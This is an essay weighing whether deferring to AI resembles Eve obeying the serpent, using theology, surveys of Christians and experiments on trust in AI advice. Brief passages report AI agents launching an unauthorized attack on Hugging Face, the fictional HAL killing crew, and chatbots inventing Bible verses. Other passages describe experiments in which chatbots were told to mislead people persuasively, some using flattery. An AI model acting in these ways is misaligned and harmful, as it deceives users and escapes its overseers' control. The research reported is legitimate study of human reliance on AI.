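DeBenedictis also separates authority from natural rank. In Luke 10 the followers of Jesus return amazed that demons submit to them, and he points out that humans rank below angels. God had given the lower creature authority over the higher one, and in his view this is what Lucifer refused to accept. If he is right, superior intelligence would not entitle a machine to rule anyone, but low rank would not disqualify it either, because authority depends on God's appointment. A believer objecting to AI on these grounds would have to argue that God has given it no authority, whatever its rank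 relative to its users.

Advice is the largest gap in the test. If a woman asks a chatbot whether to leave her job and does what it suggests, nobody is scoring her or extracting her labour. She asked the question and could have ignored the answer, so under the three classes she belongs with the writer who drafts faster. Yet her case is the most like Eve's. DeBenedictis, who believes that AI has no will, would probably look for the master behind the chatbot. He argues that a handful of companies build their own assumptions about what is true and acceptable into their models, so that AI is "a hammer already in someone's hand".

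He uses AI every day, developed the essay with writing tools he built, and says the test applies to him first.

### Whose judgment is in the answer

In The Patriot Post's *Who Will Write the Theology of the AI Age?* (2026), Robert Maginnis asks whose judgment shapes a chatbot's answer when someone asks it what the Bible teaches about forgiveness. He writes that the answer depends on the chatbot's training, its sources and moral rules that its designers chose, though people may assume that it simply consults Scripture. This matters in practice because about a third of practising Christians in a survey he cites had recently turned to AI for spiritual guidance or with questions about the Bible.

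His main example is Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, which defines the values and conduct the company wants from it. In May the company said it had sought advice from clergy, scholars and ethicists in over 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. Greg Cootsona, who directs the organisation AI & Faith, told Maginnis that Anthropic's staff seemed sincere, but that he could not tell how much religious leaders' advice would change Claude's behaviour. Maginnis objects that the company alone decides which convictions end up in the product.

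Consulting more religions may not solve this. Maginnis cites the anthropologist Webb Keane, who warns that taking moral rules out of the traditions that give them meaning may favour some religions and distort others.

If a chatbot's answer reflects its makers' judgment, then a believer who follows it is deferring to other people. That puts the believer closer to Adam, whom God faults for listening to his wife, than to Eve, who listened to an animal. The machine's rank below humans then no longer matters, and the question is whether the people who made it are reliable about God. Churchgoers have always had to ask this about preachers and the editors of study Bibles. A chatbot makes it harder to ask, because a user who reads its answer about forgiveness can't see whose judgment the answer reflects.

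Samuel James gives a different reason for caution in *Answering Your Questions About AI and Christianity (Part 2)*, a podcast from the Christian publisher Crossway. Asked how to apply biblical wisdom to a listener's own situation, he declines to give a flat answer. He says wisdom is "particular and embodied" and that "no machine or podcast guest" can settle such a question, so the listener should go to a pastor and trusted friends. His objection is that neither he nor the machine knows the listener, and it would apply to any other stranger, however wise.

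It is a better reason than rank for most everyday decisions, but it is not decisive. Someone may tell a chatbot what they would never tell their pastor, and its advice could then be quite specific to them, though it would still come from something without a body. The Vatican takes a firmer position. Again quoting Pope Francis, it teaches that the "wisdom of the heart", which lets people see their decisions and consequences as a whole, "cannot be sought from machines".

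Recommendation systems get less attention from these writers than chatbots do. In May 2024 the theologian Russell Moore wrote in Christianity Today that algorithms seem to know a person's heart better than a pastor, a spouse, or even the person does. He repeats a joke about someone who complains that his feed is full of people dancing in swimsuits, until a friend points out that it's an algorithm. People who like knitting see knitting, and people who like conspiracy theories see those. Moore considers the feed impersonal because the machine really knows only how to market to them.

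Chrysostom thought the serpent gave Eve a new desire, but the feed in Moore's joke shows the man more of what he already likes. His own appetite leads him, which is closer to Philo's picture of passions that have escaped control. A feed that gradually changed what he liked would be more like the serpent, but the joke only works if the feed hasn't done that.

Dalrymple, too, blames algorithms for making social media addictive and polarizing, without referring to Eden. The Cross and The Code comes closest to applying Genesis 3 to recommendations, mentioning children "raised by algorithmic suggestions" shortly before the serpent and his question. But the phrase is one item in a list, and the excerpted argument about idols and helpers applies no more to it than to AI-written sermons.

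### Taking dominion by building AI

Other Christians use the same verses in favour of AI. In *Logos-Like Machines*, an essay for the Catholic magazine *Crisis*, Primeau (2026) argues that Christian doctrine should lead people to expect AI and to welcome it, "in theory, at least". Primeau reasons that God made humans in his image, with intelligence and freedom, and charged them with governing and cultivating the cosmos. A creature made by a creator will naturally create, and some of its inventions will copy and extend nature, as a camera does the eye. Since the human mind is among the noblest things God made, Primeau finds it unsurprising that people have tried for centuries to imitate it.

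Primeau does not think this settles the matter. He finds it understandable, "even commendable", that some Christians see blasphemy in the imitation, because the pride that ruined humanity so often drives human genius. He notes that Genesis traces metalworking to the descendants of Cain, the first murderer. He thinks many of AI's champions are captivated by transhumanism, the project of using technology to surpass human limits, which he describes as fatally infected with "diabolical ambition".

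Some Protestants put the case more bluntly. DeBenedictis quotes one who tells every Christian to learn AI, use it and "take dominion" over it for the glory of God, and another, Josh Daws, who says AI has given the church "the keys to the factory". They point out that the gospel has always spread through the technology of its time. DeBenedictis agrees that the commission extends to AI, but objects that the printing press had no owners who could decide at scale what people printed. This understates how much authorities controlled printing, since governments licensed presses and the Catholic Church kept an index of forbidden books. Vijayesh Lal, who leads the Evangelical Fellowship of India, told Samuel's audience that the church had used print well but had been less successful with television, according to Christian Daily International.

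The idea that technology serves the created order is much older than AI. Dalrymple traces it to Hugh of Saint Victor, a medieval theologian who held that the mechanical arts could help restore the right order, in which humans are stewards of the natural world and not subject to it. Hugh's argument uses the inversion reading of the Fall in defense of technology. If the Fall left people at the mercy of nature, then a tool that frees them from drudgery repairs some of the damage. Dalrymple also sees no reason why Adam and Eve could not have had a hand shovel or a pruning hook.

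Catholic teaching since the 1960s takes a similar position. *Technology and Theology, as Artificial Intelligence Comes of Age* (Amo Usanos and Farrugia, 2026), an article in the journal *Religions*, discusses the Second Vatican Council's document *Gaudium et Spes* (1965). The council said that people had used technology to extend their mastery over nearly the whole of nature, and it connected that mastery with God's command to subdue the earth. It set the condition that human activity must serve the genuine good of the human race and let people fulfil their whole vocation.

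Pope Leo XIV builds on the same link between work and the image of God in *Magnifica Humanitas*, his first encyclical, or letter to the whole church, published on 25 May 2026. He writes that technological innovation can be "a human form of participation in the divine act of creation", and that people made in the Creator's image "in some way prolong" his work through their own. Amo Usanos and Farrugia report that Leo regards technology as ambivalent and devotes several paragraphs to technocracy, which the Vatican note describes as the belief that technology alone can solve the world's problems. He does not equate AI with human intelligence and acknowledges that its nature is hard to define.

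These writers use "dominion" in two easily confused senses. The Protestant who tells Christians to take dominion over AI treats it as one of the things people rule. Primeau and the council treat technology as a tool, like a plough, that people use to rule nature. Only the first sense gives AI a place in the created order anything like the serpent's. In the second, AI is an extension of the ruler, and the danger is that people stop doing the ruling themselves.

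The case for building AI does not contradict the warning against obeying it. Someone can agree with Primeau that making an imitation of the mind is a proper use of human gifts, and with Dalrymple that nobody should submit to it. The two views would have to diverge over a system that governs well on people's behalf. A king who rules through ministers is still king if he understands what they do and can dismiss them. Likewise, for people's use of AI to count as dominion, they would need to remain able to understand what it does and to dismiss it.

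Academic theologians have discussed technology's mastery over people for a century, mostly without mentioning the serpent. Amo Usanos and Farrugia find five main themes in recent publications on theology and AI: what AI is, what is specific to human beings, the image of God and salvation, the critique of idolatry and technocracy, and social ethics. The Fall is not among them. Their review is preliminary and doesn't rule out scholarly work on AI and Genesis 3, but the explicit comparisons with the serpent come from a newspaper, a news site and newsletters.

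The academic work closest to this claim is that of the Swiss Protestant Karl Barth, who discussed technology under the heading of sin. He counted it among the "masterless powers", forces that become nearly independent and impose themselves on humanity. In Amo Usanos and Farrugia's summary, Barth held that technology can intensify the human capacity to oppose God, and that ethical regulation of it can never be enough. Romano Guardini, the first Catholic theologian to take up the subject, was more hopeful. Writing in 1925, after the First World War had shown how destructive machines could be, he thought people could still find ways to put technology fully at their service, and that only this would keep it from dominating them.

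## Experiments and surveys on how people follow machine advice

Religious writers who warn that people let machines make their decisions seldom offer measurements, but psychologists have been measuring how people respond to machine advice since the 1990s. In 2026, several teams published experiments on how people treat an AI adviser that is sometimes wrong. This work bears on the fourth step of the argument about AI, that people act on what AI systems tell them.

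Early research concerned simple machines, such as cockpit warning systems and software that advises doctors. In 1996 Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka wrote about *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when available evidence shows it is wrong. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarizes a 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues, which documented this bias mainly in clinical software and warned that it could lead people to adopt incorrect judgments.

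In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found that people often stop using an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, and called this algorithm aversion. But in 2019 Jennifer Logg and colleagues found that people doing structured tasks often preferred an algorithm's judgment to a person's, and called this algorithm appreciation.

Those systems mostly gave a number, a warning, or a yes-or-no answer. A chatbot gives fluent reasons in the same voice on almost any subject, so a user who cannot check the answer has little basis for judging it. Steven Shaw, a researcher at the Wharton business school, told Wharton Executive Education (2026) that AI sounds confident and rarely indicates that a subject is outside its area.

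### Puzzles with planted errors

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and his colleague Gideon Nave tested what people do when a chatbot is confidently wrong. In their first experiment, they gave 359 people seven puzzles of a kind that tends to lead people to a particular wrong answer. In a famous puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the question is how much the ball costs. Ten cents comes to mind at once, but the correct answer is five cents.

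Of the participants, 121 worked alone and 238 could consult ChatGPT inside the survey. Shaw and Nave had secretly instructed ChatGPT to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, chosen at random, with a short explanation each time. Those with access opened the chat on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed right advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time.

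People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to the chatbot solved 71.0% when its answer was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. They also rated their confidence higher, at 77 out of 100 compared with 65 for people without AI, although about half of the advice was wrong. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny in place of one's own reasoning.

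The 80% figure exaggerates the chatbot's influence. Its wrong answers were the mistakes people tend to make anyway, and people working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong. Someone who thought of ten cents before the chatbot gave that answer still counts as having followed it. The drop in accuracy, about 14 points, is a better measure of the harm, though it includes puzzles on which people never opened the chat. If they did as well on those as the people working alone, opening the chat when it was wrong lowered their accuracy by about 27 points.

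The experiment also can't show why people adopted wrong answers. Shaw and Nave count everyone who did so as surrendering, but some may have read the explanation, checked it badly and been convinced, which is not deference.

In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, a 30-second limit on each puzzle made people less accurate but did not reliably change how well they told good advice from bad. In the third, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. They still accepted most of the wrong advice they asked for, but they rejected it 42.3% of the time, against 20.0% for the other participants. They also followed good advice slightly more often.

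These results bear on whether deferring to a machine is a fault, since people are easier to blame for what they could have avoided. Shaw and Nave's participants checked the machine more when they had a reason to, and not all of them relied on it. In the experiment with the time limit, 170 of the 485 participants consulted the chatbot once or never. Across all the experiments, people who trusted AI more were more likely to accept its errors, while people who enjoy hard thinking or did well on a short reasoning test were less likely to.

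### Losing a right answer

Eve heard God's command before she heard the serpent, whereas most people have no answer to a trick puzzle until they start working on it. A closer comparison is someone already confident of the right answer who then meets an adviser arguing against it. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) set up this situation in the third of four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*

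Researchers gave 420 psychology undergraduates 30 questions, mostly on physics, logic and probability, each with two possible answers. About half of the students then discussed five of their answers with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model. The researchers had told it to argue for a particular answer as effectively as it could, and had allowed it to say false things. In the first four conversations, it argued either always for the right answer or always for the wrong one. The fifth conversation was about the question the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, and the AI always argued for the wrong answer.

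Among students who learned the correct answer after each conversation, the AI that had been right four times talked 67% out of their correct answer, compared with 21% for the AI that had been wrong four times. Among students who got no such feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be chance. So students learned to distrust a bad adviser only when they were told the correct answers. The feedback also taught them to trust a good adviser, which made them more vulnerable the one time it misled them.

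In an earlier experiment with 128 students, no one told them the right answers, and the last question was one they felt unsure about. On that question, an AI that had argued for the wrong answer four times in a row persuaded 89% of them, and one that had been right every time persuaded 90%. Unsure students would change their minds by chance about 40% of the time. Trust was high from the beginning and fell only when people saw evidence of errors, whereas Jones and colleagues had expected people to distrust the AI at first and gradually come to trust it.

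People get no feedback on the answers to most religious questions. Jones and colleagues point out that the truth may never come out in historical, interpersonal and political matters. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to forgive a brother may likewise never learn whether its advice was right. A believer can check the answer against scripture or a pastor's advice, but she has to choose to do so.

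It is less clear that the students were obeying the AI. Jones and colleagues showed the other half of the students a single line from the AI that named the supposedly correct answer without giving a reason. This changed the minds of 17% on the last question, compared with 42% for the conversations. If the students were submitting to the AI's authority, an answer without a reason should have worked almost as well as an argument. Still, 17% is far more than the roughly 3% expected by chance, so some students apparently did take the AI's word for it.

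The importance of argument fits Genesis 3 quite well. The serpent gives the woman reasons to eat rather than ordering her to, and it tells her she can be like God. Jones and colleagues found that flattery was the tactic most often associated with success, whether the persuader was human or AI.

Chrysostom thought Eve should have recognized a deceiver from its first question, because it misquoted God. The students in the first experiment had more evidence than Eve, since they learned after each conversation whether the AI had been right, but they fell short of this standard. Those whose AI was always wrong noticed that it was often wrong. The AI had been instructed to mislead them, but when Jones and colleagues asked the students why it was wrong, they thought an honest mistake was about as likely as such an instruction.

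In the fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues compared the AI with human advisers, calling both "an advisor". They recruited American adults online and used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. When adviser and participant disagreed on the first question, the AI won 83% of the time and the humans 50%. On the last question, the AI's success rose from 55% if it had been right half the time to 90% if it had always been right. The same difference in record raised human advisers' success only from 45% to 51%.

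Participants may have followed whichever adviser seemed to know more, so the result may not show the trust in machines over fellow humans that religious writers fear. The AI's messages were about four times as long as those of the people it competed with, and it had more knowledge of physics. Those people also had to argue against their own answer about half of the time. They did much better when arguing for the truth (65%) than for a falsehood (33%), while the gap was smaller for the AI (78% against 63%).

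Among participants who had the AI as their adviser, 94% correctly identified it as an AI. Chrysostom's charge against Eve depended on her knowing that the serpent was her servant, but no one asked the participants whether they thought the AI ranked below them. Shaw describes AI as "an expert across all sorts of different domains", and anyone who sees it that way does not think they are taking advice from an inferior.

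### Ignoring good advice

People also reject correct advice. In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an AI adviser was right exactly 75% of the time. Participants overruled it in 30.5% of cases, and in about two-thirds of those cases it had been right. Participants must therefore have reached the right answer about 64% of the time, compared with 75% if they had always followed the adviser.

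The researchers also compared simpler and richer ways of presenting the advice. With the simplest, people followed 67.8% of the good advice and rejected 43.8% of the bad. With the richest, they followed 77.4% of the good advice but rejected only 35.4% of the bad. They were more willing to agree with the AI but no better at noticing when it was wrong. Their answers still improved because the AI was usually right.

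Studies comparing chatbots with web search also show mixed results. On average people do about equally well with either, according to the summary in *The Decision to Verify* (2026), but people answering medical questions with an AI checked facts less and did worse. In a consumer study, people using an AI search tool tended to accept the first answer they got. People who relied mostly on chatbots felt confident even when their accuracy was low, and several said the answers "made sense". The same summary describes a 2024 study by Klingbeil and colleagues in which people followed an AI over expert recommendations and clear evidence, which left them and others worse off. This result is the closest of these to automation bias in the strict sense, since better evidence was available.

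All these researchers measure accuracy, so they can show that people rely on a machine too much or too little for the task, but not that relying on it is disobedient. The participants had no duty that following the advice would break, apart from a duty to get the question right. Shaw and Nave don't regard surrender as irrational in itself, and Daily AI News' *Cognitive surrender leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds* quotes them on the possible benefits of a "statistically superior system".

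### Feeds that give no advice

Recommendation systems can influence people without advising them. The strongest evidence comes from an experiment on the social network X during the 2024 US presidential campaign. For *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,256 people, who agreed to install a browser extension that reordered their feeds for ten days. A language model identified posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party, such as posts advocating violence or rejecting cooperation across party lines, and the extension moved those posts down for some people and up for others.

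People who saw fewer hostile posts felt warmer towards the opposing party by the end of the study, and people who saw more felt colder. The researchers estimated that the change was about as large as the US normally sees in three years, according to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*. The University of Washington's *Study shows feed reordering can lower partisan hostility without removing posts* (2026) reports that the warming occurred among people of different political affiliations.

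Piccardi explains in an account for general readers that only the companies that own the platforms used to be able to run experiments like this. Such experiments are still rare. This one is valuable because the researchers chose at random whose feed to change. Comparing people who had hostile feeds with people who had calm ones would not have shown whether the feeds made people hostile or hostile people attracted such feeds.

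The participants could argue with the claim in each post, but their feelings changed because of the order of the posts, which contained no claim to accept or reject. A student who lost an argument with GPT-4.5 could have looked for the flaw in it, whereas someone scrolling through X has no argument to examine and may not notice any influence. The participants adopted nobody's judgment, so *deference* is the wrong word for what happened, and *obedience* fits even less well.

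This makes feeds a poor match for the scene in Eden, where the serpent speaks and the woman answers it. They are closer to one detail in Chrysostom's account, where the serpent gave Eve a desire she had not had. The feed in Russell Moore's joke only reflected what its user already liked, but Piccardi and colleagues showed that a feed can also change what its user feels, at least about a political party.

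The experiment did not measure what people wanted or how they behaved towards opponents, and ten days is too short to show whether the change lasted. The participants were also people willing to let researchers alter their feeds during an election. Other people wrote the posts, and the software chose which ones each participant saw under rules that the researchers wrote, so it is doubtful that the participants were influenced by a machine alone.

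### What Christians say about trusting AI

The experiments used puzzles and politics, so they don't show what believers do with religious advice. Barna Group, an American company that surveys religious life, has asked believers about this. Its release of 16 November 2026 is the source of Maginnis's figure in The Patriot Post, that about a third of practising Christians had consulted AI on faith or scripture within a month. The release also reported that 48% would trust AI with their spiritual growth. Both figures had appeared in articles Barna published earlier that year, based on a survey in November 2025. They were therefore a year old by the time of the release, which is a long time given how quickly AI changes.

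Barna surveyed 1,514 US adults online, and 442 Protestant pastors the following month, about how much they would personally trust AI's advice in various areas of life. Barna's *AI is Becoming a Spiritual Authority, Even Among Practicing Christians* (2026) reports that 48% of practising Christians would trust it "completely or somewhat" with growing spiritually. More would trust it with achieving financial stability (61%) and with having a sense of meaning or purpose (54%). Only 12% of pastors would trust it with spiritual growth.

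The word "somewhat" could describe both a woman who would let a chatbot explain a difficult psalm and a man who would let it choose his church. Barna also gives optimistic margins of error, 2.0 points for the adults and 2.8 for the pastors. The usual formula for random samples of those sizes gives about 2.5 and 4.7. Practising Christians are only some of the 1,514 adults, so the uncertainty about them is greater still.

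People say they use AI for more modest purposes than they would trust it with. Among practising Christians, 44% use it often or very often in their personal lives, compared with 31% of all adults. But Barna reports that they mostly use it to look things up, learn how to do something, get advice on a decision, follow the news or improve their writing. Questions about faith rank much lower.

About a third of practising Christians (34%) agree that spiritual advice from AI is as trustworthy as a pastor's, and 60% disagree. 83% worry that AI will misinterpret scripture, and 65% worry that it will begin to act as a replacement for God. Many of those who trust AI's spiritual advice must also worry about how it will interpret scripture. They may be worried mainly for other people, or they may trust AI as they would a knowledgeable friend who sometimes gets things wrong.

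The survey question that comes closest to measuring deference asks how AI should handle Bible passages that Christians interpret in different ways. Mbah reports in *Most pastors wary of AI misinterpreting Scripture, polling finds* that 26% of practising Christians want AI to say which interpretation is best or correct, and another 26% want it to explain the main interpretations without choosing. About a fifth want only the most widely accepted interpretation, and 19% want AI to leave such passages alone. Among pastors, 10% want a verdict and 60% want the range of views. The share of practising Christians who want a verdict is smaller than the headline about spiritual growth suggests, and some of them may want one only as something to argue with.

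Another Barna question concerned the manner people would like from an AI that discusses faith. About a quarter (26%) wanted it to sound like a warm pastor, and 18% preferred the voice of an understanding friend. A pastor has authority over a congregation and a friend is an equal, so neither role is that of a servant. But the question was about tone, and people may like a warm voice from something they regard as a tool.

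Barna carried out this research with Gloo, a technology company whose products for churches include what it calls "values-aligned AI". Gloo has a commercial interest in believers being open to AI, though the articles also prominently cover their fears about it. According to Gloo's *February Release*, roughly four in ten practising Christians have had help from AI with prayer, Bible study or spiritual growth. That is slightly higher than the figure for the past month, as expected, because the question has no time limit.

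An earlier survey, by the American Bible Society in 2024, found that the people most engaged with the Bible were more sceptical about AI, whereas Barna found that practising Christians trust it more than other Christians do. The two organizations defined their groups differently and asked different questions, so the contrast is not evidence that devout Christians have changed their minds. In Christianity Today's report on the 2024 survey, a speaker named Plake imagines a newcomer to the Bible asking AI where Jesus said something, then opening the Bible to read the passage. That person would be using AI much as earlier readers used an index.

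The survey figures all depend on people describing themselves accurately, and the experiments give a reason for caution about that. In the study by Jones and colleagues, students who received no feedback said afterwards that the AI that was always wrong had made more errors than the AI that was always right, yet they had followed both equally often on the last question. Similarly, a Christian who tells Barna that AI may misread scripture could still accept an AI's interpretation of a passage, and a survey would not reveal it.

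## Whether an AI system can stand in the serpent's place

The students who let GPT-4.5 talk them out of a right answer acted somewhat like Eve. On the inversion reading, Eve's fault was obeying a creature she was meant to rule, so the students repeated it only if GPT-4.5 ranks below them as the serpent ranked below her. Both believers and unbelievers have given reasons to doubt that it does.

### A thing that humans made

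The grant of dominion in Genesis 1:28 covers living things that move on the earth, which includes the serpent but not an AI system, since an artefact isn't alive. The biblical scholar Arthur Walker-Jones (2017), in *Naming the Human Animal*, notes that tools are "strangely absent" from Genesis 1-3 and appear only briefly at 4:22, among Cain's descendants. The only things humans make in the Eden story are loincloths of fig leaves, which God replaces with clothes of skin. Anyone who wants to give machines a rank in Genesis therefore has to extend the grant.

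A group of American evangelicals, including Russell Moore and Wayne Grudem, classed technology as part of creation in the April 2019 *Evangelical Statement of Principles* on AI. The statement denies that anyone should use "any part of creation, including any form of technology" to usurp the dominion that God gave to humans alone. It gives no argument that technology is part of creation. Of the verses listed beside the claim, Colossians 1:16 comes closest to supporting it, since Paul writes there that God created all things through Christ, visible and invisible. But Paul's examples are thrones and powers, which Christians have often taken to be angels, so a thing can evidently be part of creation without ranking below humans.

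Psalm 8, which the signatories do not cite, is a better text. The psalmist says God has given humans rule over the works of his hands and put all things under their feet. Bratcher and Reyburn (1991), in *Translation commentary on Psalm 8:6*, advise Bible translators that "the works" means everything God made, but that the psalmist is thinking mainly of animals. He goes on to list sheep and oxen, wild beasts, birds, fish, and whatever else passes along the paths of the sea. His wording is broader than that of Genesis 1, but his examples are much the same.

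The writer of the New Testament letter to the Hebrews takes "all things" literally and reasons that God left nothing outside human control (2:8). He adds that people do not yet see this, though they do see Jesus. An older commentary in OpenBible's *Psalm 8:6* likewise holds that the words are fully true only of Christ. So a Christian can use the verse to argue that humans are meant to rule computers, but the argument depends on a claim about Christ that a Jewish reader of the psalm would not accept.

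Even on the widest reading, the psalmist is talking about God's works. Augustine supplies the step from God's works to human ones in Book VIII of *City of God*. He is answering a text attributed to Hermes Trismegistus, a legendary Egyptian sage, who boasts that humans can make gods by inviting spirits into statues and grieves that the practice will die out. Augustine can think of nothing more wretched than humankind "tyrannized over by the work of his own hands". He argues that God made humans in his own image, so nothing they make can be worth more than they are. Worshipping their own products may reduce people to the level of beasts, but it can never turn those products into gods.

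This argument works well for statues, but people do owe obedience to some things they make, such as constitutions. Augustine could answer that citizens who obey a constitution are really obeying whoever had the authority to enact it, and that no such authority backs a statue. But then whether people should obey an artefact depends on whose authority backs it, and the fact that people made it no longer matters much.

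Engineers also may not make an AI system the way a carver makes a statue. Aubrey Strobel's *The machine in the garden* (The Catholic Herald, 2026) reports that Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, compares the work to putting up a garden trellis. Engineers build the structure, and something then grows alongside it. A gardener does not design the vine and may be surprised by it. The gardener still ranks above the vine, but the reason can't be that the gardener made it.

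Believers have another stake in whether making something gives the maker authority over it. *Creatures and creators* (2025), a short piece in *Religious Studies*, connects the prospect of humans creating a superhuman intelligence with old debates about God's status as creator. If making something is enough for authority, humans would have authority over such a machine for the same reason that God has authority over them. If it isn't, believers have to base God's authority on something else, such as his wisdom, and humans could hardly claim authority over a superhuman intelligence on that ground.

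The word "creature" also changes meaning when writers extend it to machines. In Genesis, a creature is a living thing with its own relationship to God. He forms the animals from the ground, gives them plants to eat and, after the flood, includes them in his covenant with Noah (9:10). He speaks to the serpent when he curses it. It is hard to say what any of this would mean for a language model.

An essay from the William Temple Foundation, a British Christian think tank, offers an answer to this problem. The essayist blames theologians for separating technology from divine creation, and recalls that Clement and Origen, two early Christian writers from Alexandria, identified Christ with a divine craftsman who works in human artefacts as well as in nature. On this view, AI would be one of the works of God's hands. But the same reasoning would include idols, and the prophets who mocked idols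 as the work of human hands evidently saw a difference.

"Creature" can also mean anything that is not God, as it does for Paul in Romans 1. An AI system is a creature in that sense, but so are angels and other people, so the word doesn't settle whether AI ranks below humans. The objection that AI is an artefact therefore succeeds against a direct appeal to Genesis 1. Augustine's argument can still place AI below humans, but only because humans made it.

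### Who is speaking

The New Testament scholar James McGrath published two essays about rogue AI on Patheos in September 2026. In the first, *Religion And Rogue AI*, he worries less about a conscious machine rising against its makers than about people regarding something they have made as divine. A week later, in *Agentic AI Apocalypse?*, he contrasts AI agents with Skynet, the computer that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films, and draws attention to "the Humans Holding the Keys".

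McGrath's first worry is also Augustine's, and it fits the comparison between AI and the serpent. The worry about who controls AI is harder to reconcile with that comparison. The serpent set out to change the woman's mind, but an AI system cannot set out to do anything if it wants nothing. A critic can then say that whoever obeys it is really obeying its developers.

Other religious leaders also put the responsibility on people. One of them, Martino, told The Washington Informer that AI is "not a god nor a devil" and that any evil lies with the people and corporations behind it. The evangelical signatories hold that technology can never be a moral agent and that God will judge people for what their tools do.

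The claim that users obey the developers is true only in some cases. Jones and Wong's team had told GPT-4.5 to argue for wrong answers, so the researchers were steering the students it misled and stood in roughly the devil's place. But nobody intends a lot of the bad advice that chatbots give. When a chatbot invents a Bible verse, its developers did not want it to. They may be to blame for the error, but a user who believes the verse has not obeyed them.

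AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, can go further from anyone's wishes. Milla Ling-Davies's *AI takeover*, in Evangelicals Now, describes a swarm of agents that launched an unauthorized attack on Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, in July 2026. The religion columnist Terry Mattingly (2026), in *Crossroads*, compares recent news of this kind with HAL 9000, the computer that kills members of a spaceship's crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. In the sequel, a scientist who helped create HAL blames the people who ordered it to hide details of the mission from the crew, because the order conflicted with HAL's basic purpose of handling information truthfully. Those people were responsible for the killings but had not wanted them, so an astronaut who followed HAL's instructions would not have been carrying out their wishes.

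In discussing a *New York Times* report on Anthropic's private meetings with religious scholars, Mattingly also asks whether an AI system might have free will and so be able to sin. One of the scholars, the Orthodox rabbi Mois Navon, noticed that the company's leaders related to Claude "like a conscious being". If Claude did have a mind and a will, it would resemble the serpent far more than a statue does, and the objection would fail. But several of the Christians who warn against being ruled by AI insist that it has no will, so they can cast it as a tempter only if someone else is speaking through it.

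Chrysostom called the snake in Eden the instrument through which the devil spoke. The Egyptian statues Augustine discusses are a closer parallel to an AI system, because humans made them. According to the text he quotes, the statues are only the bodies of the gods. Spirits live in them, foretell the future, and cause and cure diseases. Augustine thinks the spirits are real and are demons. So although he describes people as tyrannized by the work of their hands, on his own account a spirit rules them through the statue.

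In his pastormiles essay, DeBenedictis blames Lucifer for coveting human dominion. If Lucifer were behind a chatbot, its user would be giving in to a being of higher rank, not to a creature humans were meant to rule. The translators' website TIPs points out that Hebrews quotes Psalm 8 from the Greek version, in which God made humans a little lower than the angels.

If an AI system's advice reflects its developers' intentions, a user who follows it is submitting to other people. In Genesis 1:28, God grants dominion to humans together and gives no one rule over anyone else, so one company directing the lives of millions might well violate that grant. But the wrong there is some people dominating others, and critics of kings and employers have made the same complaint without appealing to the serpent. If the advice was an error that nobody intended, the user hasn't submitted to anyone.

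Chrysostom's charge holds if Eve took the speaker for a mere snake. It would also fit someone who regards a chatbot as a mere gadget but lets it overrule what he believes God has commanded. Such people may exist, but those who defer to AI more often seem to think it knows better than they do. A column in the Concord Monitor (2026) quotes the journalist Joseph Bernstein's comparison of chatbots with the oracle at Delphi, a woman whom ancient Greeks consulted, whatever her own rank, because they believed the god Apollo spoke through her. A person who consults a chatbot in that spirit has mistaken it for something higher, which is much closer to idolatry than to obeying an animal.

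### Cleverness and rank

Suppose an AI system does speak for itself, and knows more and reasons better than the person consulting it. It seems odd to call such a system an inferior. The usual reply appeals to Genesis 3:1, where the serpent is craftier than every other wild animal. It was still under human rule, so its cleverness did not raise its rank.

This reply is weaker than it looks, because the writer of Genesis compares the serpent with the other animals, not with the humans. The verse therefore doesn't settle what would follow if a beast were cleverer than its master. But the serpent does outwit the woman, and God then lowers it instead of promoting it. Psalm 8 also gives the reply a little support. Bratcher and Reyburn take its list of creatures under human rule to include the sea monsters, which are far stronger than people. On that reading, the psalmist did not think that humans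 had to surpass every creature in order to rule it.

Many evangelicals accept that AI will outdo humans. The signatories of the 2019 statement expected it to "far surpass many human abilities" but denied that it would ever match human worth. A writer for The Gospel Coalition, an American evangelical network, thinks that AI may already exceed any individual person on several measures. The writer argues that AI still cannot surpass the people who produced its training data in nature, because it lacks their consciousness, their moral agency and the image of God.

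Consciousness and moral agency, though, are capacities, like intelligence. If humans outrank AI because only humans have them, that rank lasts only as long as AI lacks them, and Rabbi Navon's dinner companions at Anthropic were already treating whether AI has them as an open question. Only the image of God gives humans a rank that doesn't depend on what AI lacks, provided that God confers the image and it isn't a name for one of these capacities.

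The reply from Genesis therefore suits the functional reading of the image of God. An appointed official can have cleverer subordinates and still hold the office. Walker-Jones quotes J. Richard Middleton, who finds a "virtual consensus" for the functional reading among biblical scholars. But Walker-Jones adds that a ruler presumably needs certain abilities to rule effectively. God's appointment might stand whatever machines can do, but it would not by itself give people those abilities.

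Readers who think that the image of God is reason face a harder problem, because they have usually explained human rule over animals by saying that humans can reason and animals cannot. Either a machine that reasons better than humans should outrank them, or reason was never why humans outranked the animals. Those who identify the image with speech, as Walker-Jones says Rashi and other medieval Jewish thinkers did, have the same problem, since chatbots are at least very good at producing speech.

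In *Matthew Henry's Commentary* on Psalm 8, the early eighteenth-century English minister calls reason man's "crown of glory" but treats dominion as a separate gift, a royal charter that God issued when he created humans and renewed after the flood. On this view, humans would keep their rank even if an AI reasoned better than they do, as long as the charter remained valid, but that rank would no longer depend on reason.

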